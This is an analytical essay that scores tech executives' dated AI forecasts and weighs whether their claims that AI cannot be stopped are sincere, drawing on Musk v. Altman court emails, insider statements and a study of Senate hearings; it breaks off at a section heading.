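Amodei's case for slowing down depends partly on a forecast that AI agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He and the other leaders have made forecasts for years, some with a date and a result that outsiders can check. Here are ten of the checkable ones, each judged at the latest date its wording allows.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Latest deadline | Result so far |
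|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" next year | End of 2020 | Failed |
| Altman, March 2021 | Within five years, programs will "read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Held |
| Zuckerberg, October 2021 | He hopes the metaverse will "reach a billion people" within a decade | October 2031 | Open, far behind |
| Andreessen Horowitz, May 2022 | Web3 could have a billion users by 2031 | End of 2031 | Open, far behind |
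| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Failed on any ordinary reading |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see" AI agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; the effect on output is unproven |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", an AI that can "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Failed |
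| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Failed; true at Anthropic about a year late, by its own count |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In two to four years, AI will do computer tasks "that take days, weeks, months" | March 2029 | Open, on course |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can work out "novel insights" | End of 2026 | Probably held |

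Six of the deadlines have passed. One of those forecasts held, one held in part and four failed.

### The metaverse and web3

In October 2021 Zuckerberg renamed the Facebook company Meta and predicted the rise of the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people would enter mainly through headsets and glasses. "We believe the metaverse will be the successor to the mobile internet," he said, according to a transcript by Rev. He gave no date for this, so it cannot be proved wrong. He was more specific in Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021), where he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce within ten years. Three months earlier, Fortune (2021) had written that he had "a spotty track record" at predicting major trends.

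Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds, lost $83.6 billion from 2020 to 2025 on revenue of $11.8 billion, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). Entrevue's *Horizon Worlds* (2026) reports that it lost another $12.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about $96 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the second-quarter loss of $4.6 billion came on sales of $431 million, or nearly $11 lost for every dollar of sales. These totals overstate the cost of the metaverse because they include spending on AI glasses, whose sales more than tripled in 2025.

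Meta confirmed in December 2025 that it was moving money from the metaverse to glasses and other wearables, Fortune (2025) reported. The next month it began cutting more than 1,000 jobs, about a tenth of the division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026). It also closed three of its own studios and Workrooms, its virtual office. In March it announced that Horizon Worlds, its flagship virtual world, would disappear from its Quest headsets in June, but it later kept some of the worlds available, according to Road to VR's *Meta is Permanently Shuttering the VR Version of 'Horizon Worlds' in June* (2026).

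Meta has only partly retreated. It still expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion this year and about $15 billion in 2027, with the savings going mainly to AI (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg told investors in October that he still believes in the long-term vision, but that "we will pace this aspect of our investment more" to deliver personal superintelligence first, according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*.

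The metaverse is a useful test of how far a company can make its own forecast come true. Meta had the money, the engineers, control of the product and a chief executive whom shareholders could not remove, but it couldn't make people want to spend their time in virtual worlds. The failure shows that Zuckerberg's confidence, even when backed by tens of billions of dollars, is weak evidence about what will happen. It doesn't show that he is wrong about superintelligence, because AI is much easier to sell to the public. Hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT, which doesn't require a headset.

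Andreessen Horowitz made a similar bet on web3, a proposed version of the internet in which users own digital assets recorded on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In May 2022 the firm raised $4.5 billion for its fourth crypto fund, and Chris Dixon, who leads its crypto investing, announced the "golden era of web3". The crypto exchange FTX collapsed six months later. Because the claim has no deadline, a defender can always say the golden era is still coming.

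The firm's first *State of Crypto* report, published the same month, made a claim that is easier to check. It suggested that web3 could reach a billion users by 2031, at a time when Ethereum, the main web3 network, had between 7 million and 50 million active users. The 2025 edition estimated that all cryptocurrencies together had 40 million to 70 million active users. From the middle of that range, the number would have to grow by about 60% a year to reach a billion by 2031.

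### Musk's deadlines

In 2016 Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. At an investor event in April 2019, he promised more than a million robotaxis by the following year, and conceded that he was sometimes not on time. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. By then Waymo, Google's sister company, was already running driverless taxis in several cities. Musk was right that driverless taxis were coming, but Tesla's service started about five years later than he had promised and with far fewer cars.

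Musk has been just as optimistic about AI. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his April 2024 forecast, which he called a "guess". Today in the Markets (2024) reports that the forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up, a condition that headlines tended to omit. This makes the forecast harder to judge, because AI companies have complained of shortages of both ever since. "Smarter" is also hard to define. A 2025 chatbot could recall more facts than any person but still failed at long tasks that ordinary employees finish.

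In the same interview Musk said that AI would probably exceed the capabilities of all humans within five years, or by the spring of 2029. In July 2026 he again estimated about five years, which moved the date to about 2031. New evidence can justify revising a forecast, but the change matters to anyone who planned around the original date.

### Engineers, agents and code

Zuckerberg's forecast about engineers, made on Joe Rogan's podcast, covered Meta and "the other companies that are basically working on this" (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2026 Meta disclosed that AI coding tools had raised its engineers' output by 30% (Rallies, *Meta Expects Reality Labs Losses to Peak in 2026*, 2026). That is a large gain if Meta measured it well, but it came from giving engineers a better tool. The forecast was for an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's job, which would let Meta get more engineering work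 done by buying computing power instead of hiring.

Meta nevertheless reorganised itself around agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 it laid off about 10% of its staff and moved some 7,000 others into AI teams. Two months later Zuckerberg told employees that progress on agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording described in The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Alexandr Wang replied on X that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry, not Meta. The 2025 forecast was also about the whole industry, so it was still wrong on Wang's reading.

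Altman forecast that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Because of the "may", no outcome could prove him wrong. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) dropped the "may" and reported that agents "will" join the workforce. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". He was right about that, particularly for programming, but he didn't return to the forecast about what companies produce. McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed flat at 37%, which gives that forecast little support, although profit and output are different things.

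On 11 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may be" writing essentially all of it in 12 months, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how it should fit with other code and whether the design was secure. Many people who quote the 90% leave this out, but it changes the meaning a good deal, because a programmer who spends a quarter of her day typing code saves at most a quarter of her day when AI does all the typing.

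He didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. But Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the code the company merged, or accepted into its products and systems, at over 80% in May 2026, and the figure passed 90% only around September. Even at the company most likely to prove him right, the forecast seems to have come true about a year late. Other companies were further from 90% when he made the forecast. In April 2025 Pichai put Google's share at more than 30%.

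The companies reported all these figures themselves, and they count differently. Google counted suggestions that its engineers accepted, and a company can raise its share by having AI write many lines that a person would not have bothered to write. Still, AI's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was wrong about the date but right about the direction and size of the change, which is a much smaller error than expecting no change.

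### Forecasts that held

Altman's best forecast is in "Moore's Law for Everything", published in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. He predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, which few people outside the industry expected at the time. Chatbots now do both for millions of people, though he made no forecast about how good the medical advice would be.

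Amodei also claims to have made a correct prediction in 2019, when he was at OpenAI. He recalls that he and his colleagues were training models for $1,000 or $10,000 and forecast that models would keep improving with scale even when they cost billions of dollars. His recollection alone would be weak evidence, since he now heads a company built on that forecast, but a paper he co-wrote in January 2020 supports his account. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* measured how steadily models' errors fell as size, data and computing power increased, and correctly predicted that larger models would keep improving.

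Amodei's claim about longer tasks is the most useful one for judging him now, because he gave a probability of "maybe 70 or 80%". He said that if the technology stalled, people might spend ten years laughing at him. The evaluator METR has a measure that fits the claim well. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's best model when Amodei spoke, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that November. A correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure beyond that.

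Sixteen hours is two working days, so AI has arguably reached "days", though mainly in software and with a failure rate that employers would not accept from a person. It has not yet reached "weeks" or "months". Progress has also been faster than METR reported in March 2025, when it found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months. At that pace, one hour in February 2025 would have become about three and a half hours by March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

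AI has improved even faster at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected and shortened the set in between.

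The specialists who wrote the Tier 4 problems already know the answers, so solving them is not the same as finding the "novel insights" Altman predicted for 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher announced in November would confirm Altman's prediction if mathematicians accept it. Even without that proof, a model that can solve nearly every problem specialists designed to be too hard for it can probably also find some things they don't know.

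Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a "GPT-5000". Chatbots trained mostly on text were soon answering such questions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

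The Brier score can be used to compare these mistakes. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 on the Olympiad, close to the worst possible score of 1. If Zuckerberg's "probably" meant 70%, he scores 0.7² = 0.49 on his prediction about the mid-level engineer. Both did worse than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.25, and the superforecasters did worse than Zuckerberg.

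### Which forecasts people remember

Comparing single questions like this is risky, because people pick the striking ones. Suppose an executive makes 40 forecasts and gets 20 right. If journalists keep mentioning half of the misses but only a tenth of the successes, the public hears of ten misses and two successes and concludes that the executive is right about 17% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

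Success distorts the record in the other direction, by making leaders look like better forecasters than they are. If 64 people each guess the outcome of six coin tosses, on average one of them gets all six right. In 2019 many researchers held strong opinions about which approach to AI would work, and those who bet on scale now run the leading companies. Amodei had measurements to support his early forecast, so it was better than a coin toss. But people now ask him for forecasts partly because of his success, and researchers who were equally confident about other approaches don't get the same invitations.

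Vague predictions cannot be scored. Altman told Bloomberg in an interview published in January 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", according to VentureBeat (2025). The deadline is January 2029, but the result will depend on what he is willing to call AGI, and he has been loose about the definition. Huang's remark that every country and every society will use intelligence infrastructure has no deadline. If audiences criticize only missed deadlines, speakers learn not to give any, so Musk and Amodei deserve some credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong.

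### Being right about what happens

If all ten forecasts had come true on time, that would be a good reason to take the speakers' next dates seriously, but it would not show that nobody could have prevented what they predicted. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code because Anthropic built it to be good at programming and let its engineers hand the work over. A company that wanted people to write half of its code could have required it.

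To learn whether people can prevent something, we need cases in which someone with the power to prevent it tried. Anyone who predicted in October 2026 that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in November had good grounds, but was wrong because the company decided to wait. Most of the failed forecasts aren't evidence either way. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 failed because Tesla's software couldn't drive well enough, not because anyone stopped him.

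An accurate forecaster can end up with a poor record because people acted on the warning. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could deplete the ozone layer, and governments later signed a treaty to phase them out. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065.

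## Do the executives believe what they say?

Musk may have believed in 2019 that Tesla would soon have a million robotaxis on the road, or he may have said so to sell cars. The missed deadline is consistent with both explanations, so we can't judge a forecaster's sincerity from his record.

Executives who say that nobody can stop AI might do so for any of four reasons. The evidence may have persuaded them. They may say it, true or not, because it attracts money or discourages regulation. Their belief may be sincere but shaped by self-interest, since anyone who runs an AI lab would like to think the technology would arrive without them. Or they may be saying what people in their position are expected to say, as a defence lawyer calls her client innocent whatever she privately thinks.

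If we could watch the executive closely, we would expect to see different things in each case.

| Reason for the claim | In private | To different audiences | When his job or interests change | When acting on it is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Says the same | Says the same | Keeps the claim unless the evidence changes | Pays |
| Strategic messaging | Admits doubts, or discusses the claim as a tool | Fits the claim to the request | Drops or reverses it quickly | Finds a reason not to pay |
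| Belief shaped by self-interest | Says the same | Says the same | Drifts towards what the new interest favours | Pays if his main interest is safe |
| Script | May say something else | Says what rivals in the same job say | Changes on taking or leaving the job | Pays what the job demands |

If executives say the same things in private as in public, that is evidence against strategic messaging and scripts, but not against self-deception, because a self-deceived executive would write the same emails as a clear-sighted one. To tell those two apart, we would have to see whether his belief changed when his interests did and the evidence didn't. It also matters which belief we are testing, since an executive can be truly afraid of AI and still exaggerate how hard it would be to stop.

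### Altman's email to Musk

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. The case made public hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Altman sent the most relevant of these emails on 25 May 2015, when he ran Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. He told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". Two transcriptions, *OpenAI Email Archives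 (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, give the same wording for Altman's email. Musk's lawsuit, as reposted by HackerNoon, omits one word without changing the meaning.

Ten years before he told the public that the takeoff had started, Altman told someone in private that AI couldn't be stopped. He had no AI company to protect then, and no AI chief executives' talking points to repeat. This is decent evidence that he didn't invent the claim for OpenAI's later investors.

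But Altman was raising money when he wrote that AI could not be stopped. Musk was rich, well connected and frightened of AI, so he would naturally have tried to stop it. Paying for another lab makes sense only if stopping AI is impossible, so Altman's claim turned Musk's fear into a reason to build. Altman may have believed the claim, but he had good reason to make it either way.

*Complaint* (Musk, 2024) accuses Altman of insincerity. It says he preyed on Musk's "humanitarian concern" about AI and calls the plan for a non-profit "hot-air philanthropy". Musk's lawyers wrote it to win a fraud claim against a competitor, so it isn't a neutral record.

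The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

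### One speaker, several audiences

Altman spoke to several audiences about AI in 2015, so comparing his statements from that year is a useful test of whether he changed his message to suit them.

| Date in 2015 | Audience | What Altman said or proposed | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | Readers of his blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and governments should regulate it | Support for regulation |
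| 25 May | Musk, a possible funder | Stopping AI is almost definitely impossible | Backing for a lab |
| 24 June | Musk | The lab should create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement" | Musk's help with governance and recruiting |
| 28 October | The US government, in an open letter prepared with Musk | AI needs regulation to be safe | Regulation |
| December | Researchers and the public, in a draft announcement | The lab's outcome is uncertain, the pay is low and AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" | Recruits |

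The October entry relies on Musk's complaint. These statements don't contradict each other, because a government can regulate a technology it can't stop. In the May email, Altman also promised to "aggressively support all regulation". But he told the possible funder that nobody could stop AI, and left this out of the opening paragraphs he drafted for recruits and the public.

He also planned how to present his views. In June he suggested holding back the letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then telling readers that starting the lab had got him thinking about what limits AI needed. He had already published his thoughts on regulation in March, so he would have been presenting an old opinion as new to make it more persuasive. According to the complaint, the letter came out in October, before the lab launched in December, so he seems to have dropped the plan.

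His co-founders thought about audiences too. Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He also wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He told Brockman "This is real" and promised to cover whatever others didn't. He ended up giving $38 million according to CBS News, or more than $44 million according to his complaint. Both figures are less than a twentieth of the $1 billion.

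In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at the magazine *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. The draft summarized the founders' view honestly but left out recruitment. These emails suggest that the founders' public statements were mostly true but selective.

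Some of Altman's former colleagues accuse him of dishonesty. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, described him as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Altman said repeatedly at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had not seen the former employees' testimony. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI lawsuit* noted that the verdict left the allegations of manipulation unresolved. Murati has since founded a rival AI company. Her remark is about how Altman treated colleagues, so it is little evidence of whether he thinks AI can be stopped.

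Altman's turn against licensing AI models between 2023 and 2025 also reveals little about whether he believes what he says, because OpenAI's interests and the evidence about China had both changed by then.

### Musk's private certainty

Musk claimed in July 2026 that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to. He had said much the same in private in February 2018, when his associate Shivon Zilis texted him that there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed down Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and urged him to use his influence. "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way," Musk replied, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He wasn't trying to sell Zilis anything, so his reply is better evidence of sincerity than Altman's email.

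His view of the competition is less reliable, because he exaggerated it on purpose. He wrote in February 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and repeated the advice to Altman in 2018. The rule is sensible for someone who wants to work harder, but it can mislead. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of winning, based on the evidence, and he plans as if it were 50%. If he then tells others it is 50%, they will think the race is closer than it is, and he may come to believe it himself.

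In December 2018 Musk said that without dramatic changes, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did get the billions he said it needed, but his forecast of exactly zero allowed no chance of that. Earlier that year he had argued that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was its only hope of matching Google. Tesla was his company, so his pessimism about OpenAI also supported giving him control of it.

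In September 2017 Musk's co-founders Brockman and Sutskever told him that he had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". OpenAI says he walked away when he didn't get majority equity and full control. Musk says in his complaint that he only briefly considered using Tesla to fund OpenAI. At the trial he gave a loftier account of his motives, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", and that "we don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome" (Fortune, 2026).

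The founders often brought up the race when they wanted money or a new corporate structure. In July 2017 Musk wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to get what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a move from non-profit research to a for-profit company and then a government project. In October 2020 Altman defended taking Microsoft's money by saying that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars. They evidently believed the race argument, or at least used it among themselves. However, lawyers chose these exhibits for a dispute about OpenAI's structure, so we should expect them to contain many arguments about structure.

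### What the insiders say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately".

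If Coxon is right, executives sound calmer in public than they are. A company that exaggerated the danger to advertise its product would sound alarmed instead. Sounding calm can still be strategic, because it reassures customers and lawmakers. Coxon didn't name the executives, so outsiders can't check the claim against their public statements.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo,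 2026), Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Hubinger's remark is good evidence that he is sincere, because Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling shares to the public when he made it. A company can boast that its product is dangerously powerful, but it gains very little from admitting that it has no plan to control what comes next.

None of this shows that AI can't be stopped, or even that these people are sure it can't be. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces Coxon's thread in Turkish translation. In it, he says that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves despite the risks. He thinks this requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down and dismiss the matter by saying that it is happening anyway, or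 use the moment to demand different conditions.

His question is some evidence for the script explanation, since he treats "it's happening anyway" as a phrase that saves people from thinking. According to the Polish RMF24 report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and concluded that it was in the same race. He also said that the industry is sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which people can use to justify pushing ahead. Musk's rule about competitors would produce something similar.

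### What they gave up

An executive who thinks AI could kill everyone still has a reason to build it if he sincerely believes it is coming regardless. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if his rivals lead and 8% if he does. He can then build the technology with a clear conscience and become very rich. A cynic who believed none of this would also build it, so we can't infer what executives believe from the fact that they keep building. Sacrifices are better evidence, especially ones that a cynic wouldn't make.

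Altman appears to have given up a large amount of money by not taking equity in OpenAI. In August 2018 he told Musk that he planned to take none, saying "I'm not doing this for the money anyway" and that he liked being free of conflicts. In October 2022 he told Musk he still had none. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, so even a 1% stake would have been worth about $8.5 billion.

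Equity isn't the only reward, though. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They said his stated reasons had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Altman also showed some doubt about OpenAI's prospects in his 2018 email, where he wrote that he might want equity if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. He could still have thought that somebody would build AGI, but this was a more modest forecast than the ones he later gave the public.

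In September 2026 Altman said that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public that year, citing safety concerns. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, an Israeli report, observers had expected the offering to raise at least $60 billion. But OpenAI may have given up very little by waiting, since analysts had already suggested in May that the offering could slip into 2027 because of the company's costs and its $1.15 trillion in infrastructure commitments.

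Amodei, by contrast, postponed Anthropic's next model during the pauses of 2026 but went ahead with a share sale that market estimates in September had put at up to $100 billion. The delay was a real sacrifice, but he kept the funding that lets Anthropic go on building.

Musk told Altman in November 2015 that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". He gave OpenAI his time and tens of millions of dollars and received no shares. But his gifts came to less than half of one per cent of a fortune that was then above $10 billion, and he was much less willing to fund a safer lab if he didn't run it. In August 2017, during the negotiations over who would control OpenAI, he agreed to hold back a quarterly donation of $5 million.

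Coxon's sacrifice is easier to interpret. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. He also kept his OpenAI equity, which could lose value if people acted on his warning. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. That makes him more credible, because someone looking for attention would have been tempted to claim that he had.

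### What the sceptics say

Yann LeCun thinks people who warn of an AI takeover are worried about the wrong thing. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," he said, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. His reason is that AI will determine what information reaches people. Other sceptics in the same report fear that talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour technology giants over smaller competitors.

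LeCun's worry doesn't depend on executives lying. An executive who sincerely thinks AI is very dangerous may well conclude that only a few trusted companies, including his own, should have it. The public would need to oppose a bad rule whether or not its sponsor was honest. LeCun also calls estimates of the probability of extinction gut feelings, and Hinton has said the same, presumably including his own estimates, but people can sincerely believe their gut feelings.

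The more cynical reading is that safety warnings are advertising. Quartz allowed that Amodei's January 2026 essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude on the day he published it. This is weak evidence, since AI companies release updates so often that almost any essay will appear close to one. Quartz makes a better point when it says that Amodei described a trap made of trillions of dollars while "standing in it, collecting revenue". That describes a conflict of interest well, but he would have this conflict whether or not he was sincere.

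Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier met the same suspicion, as it came two months before Anthropic sold shares. Alberto listed interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy to a plan that didn't go nearly far enough. He concluded that Amodei is "mostly honest", because Amodei called for safety regulation long before he was in a position to get it. That is a good reply, since the share sale can't explain a claim he made before the sale was in prospect. Karpf, who criticised the plan harshly, also thinks Amodei believes what he says, but says this isn't true of Altman or Musk.

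### Which explanation fits whom

**Amodei** almost certainly believes that AI is dangerous. His staff say similar things even when it hurts the company, and he has made sacrifices himself. It is less clear why he still thinks that nobody can stop AI. During 2026 he changed his mind about slowing down, against his commercial interest, but kept this belief, the one Anthropic needs in order to exist. He seems to be sincere but partly kept from doubt by self-interest. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because the lawsuit exposed far fewer of his private messages than of Altman's and Musk's.

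**Altman** probably believed in 2015 that AI could not be stopped, and has probably believed some version of it since. He also has the clearest record among these speakers of choosing what to tell each audience. The best explanation is that he holds the belief and uses it strategically, and Karpf seems too harsh in claiming that he doesn't believe it at all. His November 2026 proposal that labs should be willing never to build superintelligence shows that the belief can change, though he hasn't yet had to give anything up to keep that commitment.

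**Musk** is the best example of belief shaped by self-interest, and the emails support this fairly well. He privately doubted that he could slow AI down, and he did fund work to make it safer. But he repeatedly concluded that the safest course was one in which he had control. After calling for a pause when he had no frontier model, he called AI unstoppable once he had one.

**Zuckerberg** is much harder to judge. According to a reporter's email in the court archive, in 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that unless people really messed something up, machines would always be subservient, not "superhuman". By 2025 he thought superintelligence was in sight. AI had improved enormously by then, and Meta had invested heavily in it, so either the evidence or the investment could have changed his mind.

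Huang and Andreessen have left little private evidence of what they believe. Huang's abrupt change of tone about pacing and Andreessen's spending on politics are consistent with strategic messaging, but Nvidia's very large commitments to its suppliers suggest that Huang does expect customers to keep buying.

A shared script explains why the industry's leaders sound alike better than it explains why any one of them makes the argument. Barkett found that leaders of rival companies make the same rhetorical moves, and Coxon heard the same excuse at more than one lab. But Altman was making the argument before he had the job, so he can't have got it from the position. It would be easier to tell how much the job matters if the head of a frontier lab resigned and then spoke as freely as Coxon did about whether AI could be stopped.

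## Have these claims influenced lawmakers, investors and the public?

An executive's claim can influence people even if the executive doesn't believe it. But influence is hard to prove, because a senator who repeats that nobody can stop AI may have already thought so or read it in a newspaper. Good evidence would show that the claim changed a decision, for example by leading a lawmaker to drop a bill or a fund to make an investment it otherwise would not have made, though little of the evidence does.

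### What senators heard and repeated

For her March 2026 study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for the industry's influence in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from the 15 hours of testimony by theme and wrote memos on the beliefs that kept coming up. She chose these hearings because they were where senators first discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT at length. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, before money and habit fix their choices.

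Leach found that senators took up three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect the country's values and interests. She calls the last belief AI nationalism.

One claim about AI's benefits may have lost its qualification as it passed from a witness to a senator. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not do so yet. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. He may have been speaking loosely, or have heard the same promise elsewhere.

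The evidence that claims of inevitability influenced lawmakers is weaker. At the hearing in May, Senator Cory Booker said, "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle." William Dally of Nvidia used the same metaphor in September, too late to have been Booker's source. The metaphor is a cliché, and both men could have picked it up anywhere.

In July 2023, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers. Leach thinks the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not slow AI down. But his complaint about enforcement may have been a call for more of it, and he evidently still favoured regulation. Less than two months later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced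 models.

Leach also notes that Altman never called AI inevitable at the hearings. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people have time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once". She calls this a false dichotomy because it leaves out the option of not building the system. People who aren't selling AI use such language too. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told the senators that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Four months earlier, he had signed the open letter calling for a pause, so he presumably thought people could resist that pull.

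The study had no second coder to check whether another reader would sort the passages the same way. It also doesn't compare senators' beliefs before and after the testimony, so it can't show that the industry changed their minds. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the witnesses, saying that 21 people testified but also that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes eight of them simply as tech industry, with three more partly in it and two who had left it. Several of those last five are prominent critics of AI companies, so Leach's description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the industry makes them sound more uniform than they were.

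Still, her concern has a precedent. She cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives presented privacy as a matter of individual choice and control at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, though the executives' choice of words is only one possible reason.

### Laws that passed anyway

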